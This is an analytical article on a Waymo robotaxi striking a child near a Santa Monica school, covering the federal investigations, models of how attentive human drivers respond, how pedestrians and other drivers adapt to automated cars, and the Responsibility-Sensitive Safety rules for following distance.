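It is also unclear whether the car had been speeding. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that a car travelling at 17 mph so soon after the boundary was probably going faster than 15 mph before it. But the car had just turned at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. If it began to brake about 9 metres past the boundary, it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at 0.7 m/s². Newton also says the NTSB found no evidence of speeding, but the NTSB made no finding either way in its preliminary account.

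### Two open investigations

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's system. NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency said it would also look at how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to the speed limit there, and what the car did after the impact.

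The regulator then sent Waymo a long list of questions, including how it maps school zones, how often its cars have driven through them, and how they detect children and groups of children. It also asked for video of the crash synchronised with the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for the people around it. These could show whether the software had allowed for a child before one appeared. Waymo replied, but the public copy of its response appears to omit the answers.

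Neither agency seems to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and lists the crash under ongoing investigations on its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal on 9 November 2026 mentioned NHTSA's investigation but gave no outcome.

### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company voluntarily contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash and would cooperate fully. Waymo says, in a passage quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, that its technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the stopped vehicle, and that the car then braked hard.

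Waymo wrote that, based on its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company called the robotaxi's lower impact speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver", according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026).

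If the figures are right, the difference in speed matters a great deal to the child, because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. A car at 14 mph has more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph. Waymo also set a demanding standard by comparing its car with an attentive driver, since real drivers are sometimes looking at a phone or searching for a parking space. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that the collision would have been "a lot more severe at a higher speed". Waymo's general claim about safety is also supported by its overall crash record, which shows far fewer pedestrian injuries than the human benchmark.

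The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video, but a rough calculation suggests that it is plausible. If the car and the human driver both brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit for a car on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. To reach the same spot at 14 mph, the human driver must therefore start braking 2 metres later than the car did, a delay of about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. People need much of that time to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake.

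In the same calculation, the estimated impact speed is sensitive to when the modelled human driver brakes. Braking a tenth of a second earlier would lower it to about 12 mph, and braking a tenth of a second later would raise it to 16 mph.

### When the clock starts

In 2022, Waymo published a benchmark based on a model driver it calls NIEON, meaning non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict. Estimating how such a driver would do in a given crash requires determining when the driver would respond.

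In a laboratory, an experimenter can switch on a light and time how long someone takes to press a pedal. Traffic rarely has such a clear starting signal. A pedestrian may glance at the road, shift her weight and take a step before it is obvious that she is crossing. An analyst who starts the clock at the glance will measure a much longer response time than one who starts it at the step.

Engström and colleagues proposed a solution in 2022, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises. They measure response time from the moment the driver first sees surprising evidence of something that calls for a response. Surprise measures how far other people's behaviour departs from what the driver expected. The driver responds once enough surprising evidence has built up.

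One measure of surprise, called residual information, compares what happened with what seemed most likely:

surprise = ln(p_max / p)

Here p is the probability the driver had assigned to what happened, and p_max is the probability of the most likely outcome. If the most likely outcome happens, the surprise is zero.

Suppose a driver gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 90% chance of standing still over the next moment and a 10% chance of taking a step towards the road. One step has a surprise of ln 9, or 2.2. If the driver responds once total surprise reaches 6, and the probabilities stay the same, three steps trigger a response. A sudden leap into the road, which the driver had given a 0.1% chance, has a surprise of 6.8 and triggers a response at once, though the driver still needs time to press the brake.

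Researchers fit a model like this to recorded conflicts. They work out when surprising evidence began to appear and when the driver reacted, then adjust the model until its response times match the drivers'. The model works best for events like those in the recordings. One fitted mostly to vehicles braking ahead might predict the wrong response time for a child running out from the side.

Peer review of the method also doesn't show that 14 mph is correct for this crash. The result depends on how fast the girl was moving, how hard the modelled driver brakes, and when she first became visible from a driver's seat, which is lower than the sensors on a Waymo car's roof. The NTSB has the video, so it could check these assumptions.

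### How fast a careful driver would have approached

Even if the 14 mph estimate is exactly right, it covers only how an attentive driver would react once the girl emerged, presumably while traveling at the car's speed of 17 mph. NHTSA wants to know about the seconds before that. A driver who saw a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning might already have slowed down.

A slightly lower approach speed would have mattered. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The Waymo car's braking reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253, and the modelled driver's by 17² − 14² = 93. The table subtracts these amounts from the squares of lower approach speeds, assuming that braking starts at the same place.

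| Approach speed | Impact speed with the Waymo car's braking | Impact speed with the attentive driver's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph | 13 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | 3 mph |

On these figures, the Waymo car would not have hit the girl if it had kept to the 15 mph limit that ended about 12 metres before the crash. An attentive human who approached at 11 mph would have hit her at about 5 mph, no harder than the car did.

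The table is pessimistic for slower drivers, who cover less ground while reacting and so start braking farther from the girl. If the modelled driver takes a full second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², an approach speed of 14.5 mph is enough to match the car's result. A slower car would also have given the girl, who was almost past it, more time to get clear.

A surprise-based model has trouble accounting for this sort of preparation. A driver who thinks there is a one in five chance that a child will run out is less surprised when one does than a driver who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. If response time depended only on surprise at the child's movement, the more careful driver could respond later. But that driver would probably have slowed down or moved a foot over the brake before any child appeared.

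Waymo could reasonably reply that this is hindsight. The car was well below the 25 mph limit at the crash site, and cars pass lines of stopped vehicles all the time without anyone running out. Slowing down also can't remove the danger entirely, since a child can run out too close for a car to stop even from 10 mph.

But slowing from 17 mph to 10 there would have added only about three seconds, since a queue of five vehicles is perhaps 35 metres long. That delay seems worthwhile outside a school at drop-off time, though it might not be beside every row of parked cars in the city. Measuring how fast people drive past that school on an ordinary morning would help in judging Waymo's comparison. The comparison is too favourable to the car if most attentive drivers go at 12 mph, and not favourable enough if they go at 25 mph.

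### Trusting other drivers until they break a rule

A fuller model of an attentive driver must also cover what the driver expects and plans, not only when they react. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, presents such a model for emergencies between vehicles. The researchers wanted a single model to predict when a driver responds, whether they brake or swerve, and how hard. They doubted that a model trained only on recorded driving could do this, because the recordings contain too few emergencies.

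Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people and animals act to minimise surprise. "Surprise" here includes failing to get what one wants, so a driver who prefers not to crash finds a likely crash surprising. The modelled driver picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G:

G(plan) = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is high when a plan is likely to lead to what the driver wants, and it plays much the same role as the reward in inverse planning. In this model, the driver wants to keep up speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, avoid collisions or make them less severe, and keep a safe margin. Epistemic value is high when a plan is likely to provide useful information, such as a better view. Epistemic value makes little difference in these emergencies, where the driver has no time to look for more information.

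The model limits what the driver can perceive. People judge how fast they are closing on a vehicle partly from how quickly the angle it fills in their view grows. For a vehicle of width W at distance d, closing at speed v, this rate is roughly W × v / d². For a car 1.8 metres wide closing at 3 metres per second, the angle grows by 0.006 radians per second at 30 metres, but only 0.0015 at 60 metres. The modelled driver doesn't notice the change if the rate is below a threshold.

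The model forecasts another vehicle's movement by sampling many physically possible paths. Some of these swerve into the driver's lane, and a driver who judged their likelihood by physics alone would dodge every oncoming car. Schumann and colleagues therefore make a path less likely if it takes the other vehicle further from normal driving than it already is, which they call norm conditioning.

Suppose an oncoming car has a 10% chance of drifting across the centre line based on physics alone, and the norm makes such paths a hundred times less likely. The forecast chance falls to about 0.1%, and the driver carries on as usual. Once the car has visibly started to cross, the model relaxes the assumption that the car will follow the rules, and paths that continue into the driver's lane become much more likely.

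Uber's software in Tempe also assumed orderly traffic, but it had no comparable way to drop that assumption. Norm conditioning is closer to the confidence updates in the walking experiments, but it describes how a human driver loses trust in someone else and how long that takes.

The delay comes from accumulated surprise. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, give the rule in a compact form:

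E_t = E_(t−1) + λ × ε_t

At each step, ε_t is the difference between the best value the driver could hope for and the value they expect from their current plan. The number λ sets how quickly the surprise adds up. While the total E stays below a threshold, the driver keeps to the plan and extends it by one step. When E reaches the threshold, the driver looks for a new plan.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1 and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. If the plan has become slightly worse and each step adds 0.1, the driver takes 2 seconds to reconsider. If a crash looks likely and each step adds 0.5, the driver takes 0.4 seconds. The driver still may not find the best response, because drivers in the model can consider only a limited number of plans.

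### Three simulated emergencies

Schumann and colleagues first tested the model on a scenario in which the vehicle ahead brakes hard. In one example, both vehicles were travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) with a gap of 1.5 seconds. The modelled driver took 0.6 seconds to notice the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

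In 896 simulations with different speeds and gaps, the modelled driver responded later when the gap was larger and braked harder when the situation was more urgent, as people did in earlier studies. The response time levelled off at about one second for gaps of 1.5 seconds or less, and the model crashed only at the shortest gap, half a second. The human data don't cover gaps that short, so this last prediction remains untested.

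In the second scenario, an oncoming vehicle steers into the driver's lane. The human data came from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 people in each of three conditions. When the vehicle cut across steeply, most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it only partly entered their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. When it came at an angle in between, it headed straight for them, and most crashed.

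The model reproduced this pattern and crashed in 82% of its runs in the middle condition. In the example that Schumann and colleagues describe, the modelled driver first brakes and steers slightly towards the shoulder. Norm conditioning makes the driver expect the other vehicle to return to its lane, in which case this response would be sensible. By the time the driver abandons this expectation, there is no escape route left. The assumption that others will follow the norms makes ordinary driving possible, but it probably contributes to the crash.

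Limited planning also contributed to the collisions. When the researchers let the modelled driver consider ten times as many plans, the collision rate in the middle condition fell from 82% to 52%. An automated car can compare far more plans than a person in the same time, so it could avoid some of these crashes without predicting the other vehicle's movements any better.

The model matched the typical response times of the Leeds drivers, who responded about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the incursion began. It didn't reproduce how the timing of their steering varied between the three conditions. In the shallow condition, it usually steered at least half a second later than the drivers did.

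Schumann and colleagues had adjusted the model by hand to fit these first two scenarios, so the third is the better test. They kept the same settings and compared the model with a simulator study in Guelph, Canada. The driver approaches an intersection on a green light, and a vehicle from the right turns on red into the driver's lane without yielding. In one version the vehicle waits at the stop line first, and in the other it never stops. The comparison used 26 people's first encounters with each version, because people reacted differently once they had learned to expect the danger.

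In one simulated run of the first version, the modelled driver reconsidered the plan 2.8 seconds after the other vehicle began to move, then braked and steered into the next lane. In a run of the second version, the driver crashed. Schumann and colleagues report that the model closely reproduced when people responded and which responses they chose.

The good results without refitting are encouraging, but the test was narrow. The other vehicle followed a fixed path and didn't react to the driver. The researchers also chose by hand which norm applied in each scenario, such as staying in lane or giving way, while a car in traffic would have to work that out itself. All three scenarios involved a vehicle the driver could see.

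### Losing trust at a give-way sign

The 2026 paper uses the model to study drivers' emotions, which it describes with two quantities: how much better or worse things are going than the driver expected, and how uncertain the driver is about a collision. Schumann and colleagues ran 128 simulations in each of two scenarios, half of them with another driver who broke the rules. They compared the results with patterns reported in earlier research, not with new measurements of people.

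One scenario shows how trust breaks down. The modelled driver approaches an intersection on the priority road at 10 metres per second, from 65 metres away. Another vehicle approaches a give-way sign at the same speed, from 3.25 metres further back. If that vehicle brakes after two seconds, the modelled driver continues undisturbed.

In the other version, the other car doesn't brake. After three seconds, the modelled driver starts to lose trust that it will give way, because doing so would require increasingly hard braking. At constant speed, the braking needed to stop at the intersection rises from 1.3 m/s² at three seconds to 2.7 m/s² at five. In one run, the modelled driver gives up priority and brakes at five seconds, which avoids the collision. In another, the modelled driver brakes too late and crashes.

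An automated car could use the same clue without waiting as long. It can measure the other vehicle's speed precisely and recalculate, many times a second, how hard that vehicle would have to brake to give way. But if it predicted too early that the other driver would not give way, it would brake for every driver who likes to stop late.

### Pedestrians the car can't see

In Santa Monica, there was no visible rule-breaking to react to until the girl emerged. The methods in the earlier experiments would have had the same problem, because they forecast only people the sensors have already detected. A predictor can't estimate the goal or rationality coefficient of a child it hasn't seen, so it first has to allow for the possibility that a child is there.

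In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) apply active inference to this problem. They build on work by Engström and colleagues, who used active inference to model how drivers handle blocked views. Chen and colleagues aim to control an automated car rather than imitate a human driver.

Their software keeps many hypotheses about what is behind an obstacle such as a parked vehicle. In some, nobody is there, while in others a pedestrian is standing at a particular spot and may walk or run into the road as the car approaches. The software gives each hypothesis a weight, which it updates as the car gets closer and its sensors detect more.

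An ordinary Bayesian update would make the car underestimate the chance that a pedestrian is hidden from view. Suppose the software starts with a 10% chance that a pedestrian is behind an SUV, and assumes that anyone there has a 50% chance of stepping out each second. If nobody appears for three seconds, the probability that someone is there falls to 1.4%, even though the car still can't see behind the SUV and a child could be waiting there for her mother to hand her a bag.

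Chen and colleagues prevent this with a "conditional reset." If a hypothesis predicts that the pedestrian should be visible by now and she isn't, the software moves her back to her starting position instead of reducing the hypothesis's weight, but only while that position remains hidden. In the example, the probability stays at 10% until the car can see behind the SUV. This is deliberately cautious, because three seconds without anyone appearing is at least weak evidence that nobody is there.

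When the planner compares possible plans, it also makes a small share of the imagined pedestrians suddenly run, freeze or turn back. Such behaviour is unlikely, so random sampling would often leave it out, as it does in Waymo's learned predictors. The added behaviour affects only the planning, not the software's estimate of whether somebody is there.

This makes the planner give dangerous behavior more weight than its own forecasts justify. If 5% of the simulated pedestrians suddenly run and only 0.1% of real ones do, the planner gives running fifty times too much weight. An engineer might accept that near a school, but on a street lined with parked cars, it could make the car slow down for block after block.

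Epistemic value matters more here than in the emergencies between vehicles. The planner gives a higher score to plans likely to reveal whether a pedestrian is present, so the scoring favors getting a better view as well as slowing down. In simulation, Chen and colleagues found that their method had significantly fewer collisions than a rule-based planner, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, and a car that reacted only to visible pedestrians.

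The researchers based the simulated pedestrians on their own assumptions, including that pedestrians cross at a right angle to the lane. On real streets, the software would also need a realistic starting probability that someone is hidden. That probability is surely higher beside a school at 8:30 on a weekday than on the same street at midnight. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the school, so its software had access to the location and time. Waymo's answers to NHTSA's questions about school zones and groups of children should help show whether the software used that information.

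## Pedestrians and drivers who adapt to a cautious car

Pedestrians may behave differently around a driverless car than around one driven by a person. Most traffic recordings show people dealing with human drivers, who are sometimes distracted, impatient or drunk. Even in the 500,000 hours of driving behind Waymo's study of larger predictors, a safety driver sat at the wheel. A pedestrian who knows that a car has no driver and will stop for her has less reason to wait. A forecast based on these recordings can therefore be wrong about her even though she is acting sensibly.

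### The crossing game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) analyses this problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the car each want to go first, and the worst outcome is that neither yields. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the pedestrian's listed first.

| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
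|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, 0 | −1000, −1000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The pedestrian's best choice depends on q, the chance she gives that the car won't stop. Crossing is worth (1 − q) − 1000 × q on average, so it is better than waiting only when q is below about 0.1%. If one human driver in a hundred fails to stop, she should wait. Millard-Ball writes that pedestrians on most streets today yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose.

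If she is sure that a driverless car will stop, q is zero and crossing becomes her best choice. Her belief about the car has changed, but her reward and rationality coefficient haven't. An inverse-planning model that included this belief could predict the change in her behavior before anyone had recorded it.

The pedestrian must also leave the car enough distance to brake, and she has to recognise that it is driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* noted. If she can't tell, her risk depends on what share of cars are driverless. If one human driver in a hundred fails to stop, about 90% of cars would have to be driverless before crossing became worthwhile.

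Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, solved a similar game for a cyclist at a zebra crossing. In the solution, the cyclist always rides across in front of an automated car. With a human driver, the cyclist yields 94% of the time and the driver stops 97% of the time. Real drivers seem unlikely to stop so often for cyclists who nearly always wait. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, found that drivers and pedestrians don't follow the equilibrium that such games predict. The prediction that cyclists yield less to automated cars is therefore more believable than the percentages.

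Millard-Ball thinks pedestrians could come to dominate dense city centres, slowing automated cars so much that people switch to walking or cycling for some trips. In a passage quoted by UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he likened a passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities could accept this and redesign streets for walking, or put up fences and punish jaywalking.

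When Michieli and Badia added a fine of 15 points for crossing and raised the payoff for waiting from 3 to 15, the cyclist always yielded to the automated car. The fine alone would not have been enough, because it lowers the payoff for riding across in front of a stopped car from 20 to 5, which is still more than the original 3 for waiting.

### What pedestrians say and do

Surveys give some support to the game. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises a survey in which 493 people in Australia reported a greater intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than human-driven ones, and saw less risk in doing so.

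Other respondents were much more cautious. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 41% said they would wait for a driverless car to stop before crossing, and only 0.65% said they would cross immediately. When the car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians, 8.5% said they would cross immediately. The percentages fit a sample of 153 people, so this was a rise from one person to 13. The rise is consistent with people becoming bolder once they are sure the car will yield, but survey answers may not match what people do on the street.

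In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested 27 people in front of a real automated vehicle. Their software is meant to prevent the "freezing robot" problem by keeping a small chance that the vehicle won't yield. It divides the approach into short steps, in which the vehicle and the pedestrian can each go fast or slow, and works backwards from the collision point to find the best odds for each choice.

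In a single-step version of the model, suppose slowing down always causes a one-second delay, and a collision is as bad for each side as C seconds of delay. Going fast is then as good as slowing down if the other side has a 1/C chance of going fast. Soni and Fox gave their vehicle a C of 100, which makes that chance 1% in this simplified version. In the full model, the chance of yielding at each step rises as the two sides get closer.

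Each participant made 20 crossings. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to a similar pace. A passenger held a switch that could stop the vehicle at once. The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best when C was only three seconds, far too low for a real collision. The slow vehicle and the passenger's switch probably made a collision seem unlikely or harmless, and the model also counted coming uncomfortably close as a collision.

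Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of the conflicts. That figure can't be applied to real streets, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss, which pushed the results towards an even split. Soni and Fox also didn't compare the vehicle with one that always yielded, so the experiment doesn't show that the threat made people more careful.

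The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive if no one had been there to stop the vehicle. Three incidents are weak evidence of how common this behaviour is, but they are direct examples of people taking more risk because they expected someone to stop the vehicle.

A car's braking can also encourage people to cross, whether or not they know it is driverless. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares simulated pedestrians with earlier human data, in which people started crossing sooner when a vehicle braked earlier and stopped farther from the crosswalk. Pedestrians may therefore respond differently to a cautious car that brakes early than they do in recordings of drivers who brake late.

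### Drivers who cut in, overtake and follow

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares how drivers treat automated and human-driven cars. It searched 25,906 scenes in Waymo's public dataset for drivers who changed lanes into a gap just ahead of another vehicle.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
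| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers who cut in closer to a Waymo car may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and judged the smaller gap to be safe. A planner has to handle the shorter gaps either way. Alhuraish and colleagues still found a difference when they compared cut-ins at similar speeds, with a median gap of 7.51 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.25 metres in front of human-driven cars. The difference is modest, since a randomly chosen gap in front of the Waymo car is shorter than one in front of a human-driven car about 57% of the time.

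The researchers also treat the cutting-in vehicles' higher relative speed as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to accommodate them. But a faster vehicle that moves in ahead is pulling away. At the median difference of 6.9 km/h, the gap would grow by almost 2 metres in the first second. The measurements are also inconsistent. The median of the smallest distance during each lane change is 12.1 metres, although the smallest distance can't exceed the gap at any moment of the same lane change.

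Experiments can isolate the effect of what a driver believes about the other car. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested this by putting a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker on a car that a professional drove by hand. Eighteen Dutch drivers lowered a hand at the last moment they would pull out in front of it. They accepted smaller gaps when the car looked automated, and interacted with it more closely after hearing positive information about its behavior.

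But *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) found that believing a person was driving an oncoming car had no significant effect on drivers' decisions to overtake in a simulator (p = 0.29). Thirty people made 3,438 decisions about whether to overtake as the car approached. Software always controlled the car, but in half the drives they believed that the experimenter was driving it.

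Mohammad and colleagues point out that in the studies reporting smaller gaps, researchers had told participants how automated cars would behave, while several studies without such information found no effect. This fits the crossing game, in which the label "driverless" matters only if it changes what people expect the car to do. TRL, a transport research organisation, likewise concluded from a British pilot study that drivers didn't know enough about automated cars to treat them differently, but might adapt with more exposure.

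In an experiment on public roads, drivers were curious about a car labeled as self-driving but showed little sign of exploiting it. For *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (2026), Jenness, Benedick and colleagues drove a Cadillac along Maryland highways in 2019, sometimes with signs saying that it was self-driving. With the signs on, passing drivers stared more, took longer to pass and more often moved out of the adjacent lane. The signs made no significant difference to cut-ins or tailgating. The signs were a novelty to these drivers, so the results may not apply in San Francisco, where people meet driverless taxis every day.

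Drivers may leave more or less room when they follow an automated car. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He applied inverse reinforcement learning to 264 cases of drivers following a Waymo car and 1,376 of drivers following a human-driven one, all from Waymo's public data. At 12 to 16 metres per second, the inferred reward for calmer drivers was highest 22 to 28 metres behind a Waymo car and 14 to 20 metres behind a human-driven one.

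The difference is smaller in the raw averages. Calmer drivers stayed about 2.7 seconds behind both Waymo and human-driven cars, while more aggressive drivers stayed 2.2 seconds behind Waymo cars and 2.0 seconds behind human-driven ones. Waymo cars may also drive more smoothly, so the data can't show whether the drivers behind them recognised the car or just responded to its movement.

By contrast, Soni, Reddy and colleagues list two American field tests, with nine drivers each, in which people followed automated cars more closely. In a Chinese test with ten drivers, people left less room if they trusted automation and more if they distrusted it. Applying the same correction to every driver would therefore make some forecasts worse.

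### Braking that surprises the driver behind

A driver who follows closely is also predicting, usually that the car ahead won't brake hard on a clear road. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard to a stop, the follower hits the car ahead whenever their response time is longer than the gap in seconds. With a one-second gap, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond will crash.

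In December 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car had braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. The agency collected data on 7,632 hard-braking events, which included all braking above certain thresholds, whether or not it was appropriate. It concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured people and involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian.

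Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes of the unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision at short range, or the car could react to a supposed danger ahead. In the first case, the car could cause a collision by braking to avoid one. Neither Cruise nor NHTSA says how many crashes resulted from such wrong predictions.

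Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related and disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. The company had presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. It still recalled the earlier software on 1,194 vehicles in August 2024. NHTSA closed the inquiry that month, citing the recall and data showing fewer hard-braking incidents after software updates.

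Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end crashes as human drivers, so cautious driving doesn't necessarily mean more of them overall. But a car that brakes for unlikely dangers needs to account for the driver behind it, because stopping can also cause a collision.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

By 2025, Waymo was making its cars less passive. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars that began to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco pedestrian reported that a Waymo car started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. He said he was "taken off guard", so the change had also made him mispredict the car.

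Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. According to EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*, the cars are still programmed to follow traffic laws, but Waymo also expects them to use "common sense". The article also mentions rolling stops and illegal U-turns.

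Wilkins argued in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that driving more aggressively weakens the case for self-driving cars as a safer alternative. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* raised the concern that a car can be safer on average and still lose public support if people find it impatient or unpredictable.

In its defence, Waymo cited 91% fewer accidents than human drivers over roughly 100 million miles, according to SlashGear's *Waymo's Self-Driving Taxis Seemingly Go Off The Rails In San Francisco*. The figure probably refers to crashes with serious injuries, since the reduction for all injury crashes is smaller. The later record is still very good and includes months of more assertive driving, which counts against the fear that the change made the cars dangerous. But it combines those months with earlier, more cautious driving, so we can't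 tell from it whether the change raised or lowered the risk.

The manoeuvres in these reports also do little to change the crossing game. A car that starts rolling behind a pedestrian saves a few seconds, but the next pedestrian still has good reason to believe it will stop for her. An engineer who wanted her to hesitate would have to give her some reason to doubt that the car will stop.

Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle could do this by coming uncomfortably close instead of risking a collision. If a pedestrian disliked a close approach ten times as much as they liked crossing quickly, a 9% chance of one would make waiting the better choice. This would be hard to justify on a road, because a child or a distracted adult might not notice the threat, and a deliberate near miss leaves less margin for error if the car's forecast is wrong.

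### From the car's driving to its training data

Suppose 5% of pedestrians at a crossing step out in front of a human driver, but 20% step out in front of a driverless car once they have learned that it stops. A predictor trained on recordings from human-driven cars forecasts 5%. If a fifth of its training data comes from driverless cars and its inputs don't distinguish the two kinds of car, it forecasts 8%. With enough new data it correctly forecasts 20%, and the planner slows the car for more people. More pedestrians may then learn that stepping out is safe, which could raise the share again.

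The same feedback can also make the cars less cautious. If they drive more assertively, fewer people step out, the predictor learns that pedestrians usually wait, and the planner slows down less often. Predictions could be accurate on recent recordings under either style of driving, so engineers can't tell from accuracy alone which style is better.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra room when a vehicle in the next lane might cut in. The extra room would make close cut-ins safer. But if drivers cut in closely because the car backs off, backing off sooner might encourage them to leave even shorter gaps. A simulator that takes its gaps from human-driven traffic would not reproduce this response.

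Only parts of the loop have direct evidence. Waymo has confirmed that it changed how its cars drive, and it now collects far more driverless miles than manual ones. The cut-in and following studies found that people treat automated cars differently, but they compared two kinds of car instead of tracking the same streets as the software changed. The spread of bolder crossing through a whole city is a prediction from Millard-Ball's model. The final step, in which a retrained predictor changes the car's driving and people adapt again, is an inference from how companies train their software.

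Waymo could test more of the loop by recording how people behave at the same crossings before and after a software update. It would have to update some cities earlier than others and compare how often people step out in each. Updating only half the cars in a city wouldn't work well, because pedestrians couldn't tell which cars had the update and would adapt to the mixture.

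## Safety rules that fix which behaviour a car must expect

Some engineers prefer to fix in advance what the car expects of people, rather than let a predictor keep changing those expectations as it learns from recent traffic. They set limits on what other road users may reasonably do, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, and require the automated car to stay safe whatever those road users do within the limits. The car then doesn't need to predict which behaviour is most likely, but someone has to decide which behaviour counts as reasonable.

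*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the best-known proposal of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, started from the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turned it into five rules. A car must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it can't see, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

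### How far to stay behind the car ahead

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the first rule becomes a minimum gap:

d_min = max(0, v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max))

Here d_min is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car, and v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate in that time. After that it must brake at b_min or harder, and b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car ahead. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

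Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 6 m/s². The rear car then needs 47 metres to stop. The table shows how the required gap depends on the braking the rear car expects from the car ahead. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking expected (b_max) | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
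|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 10 m/s² | 27 m | 2,250 |
| No limit | 47 m | 1,380 |

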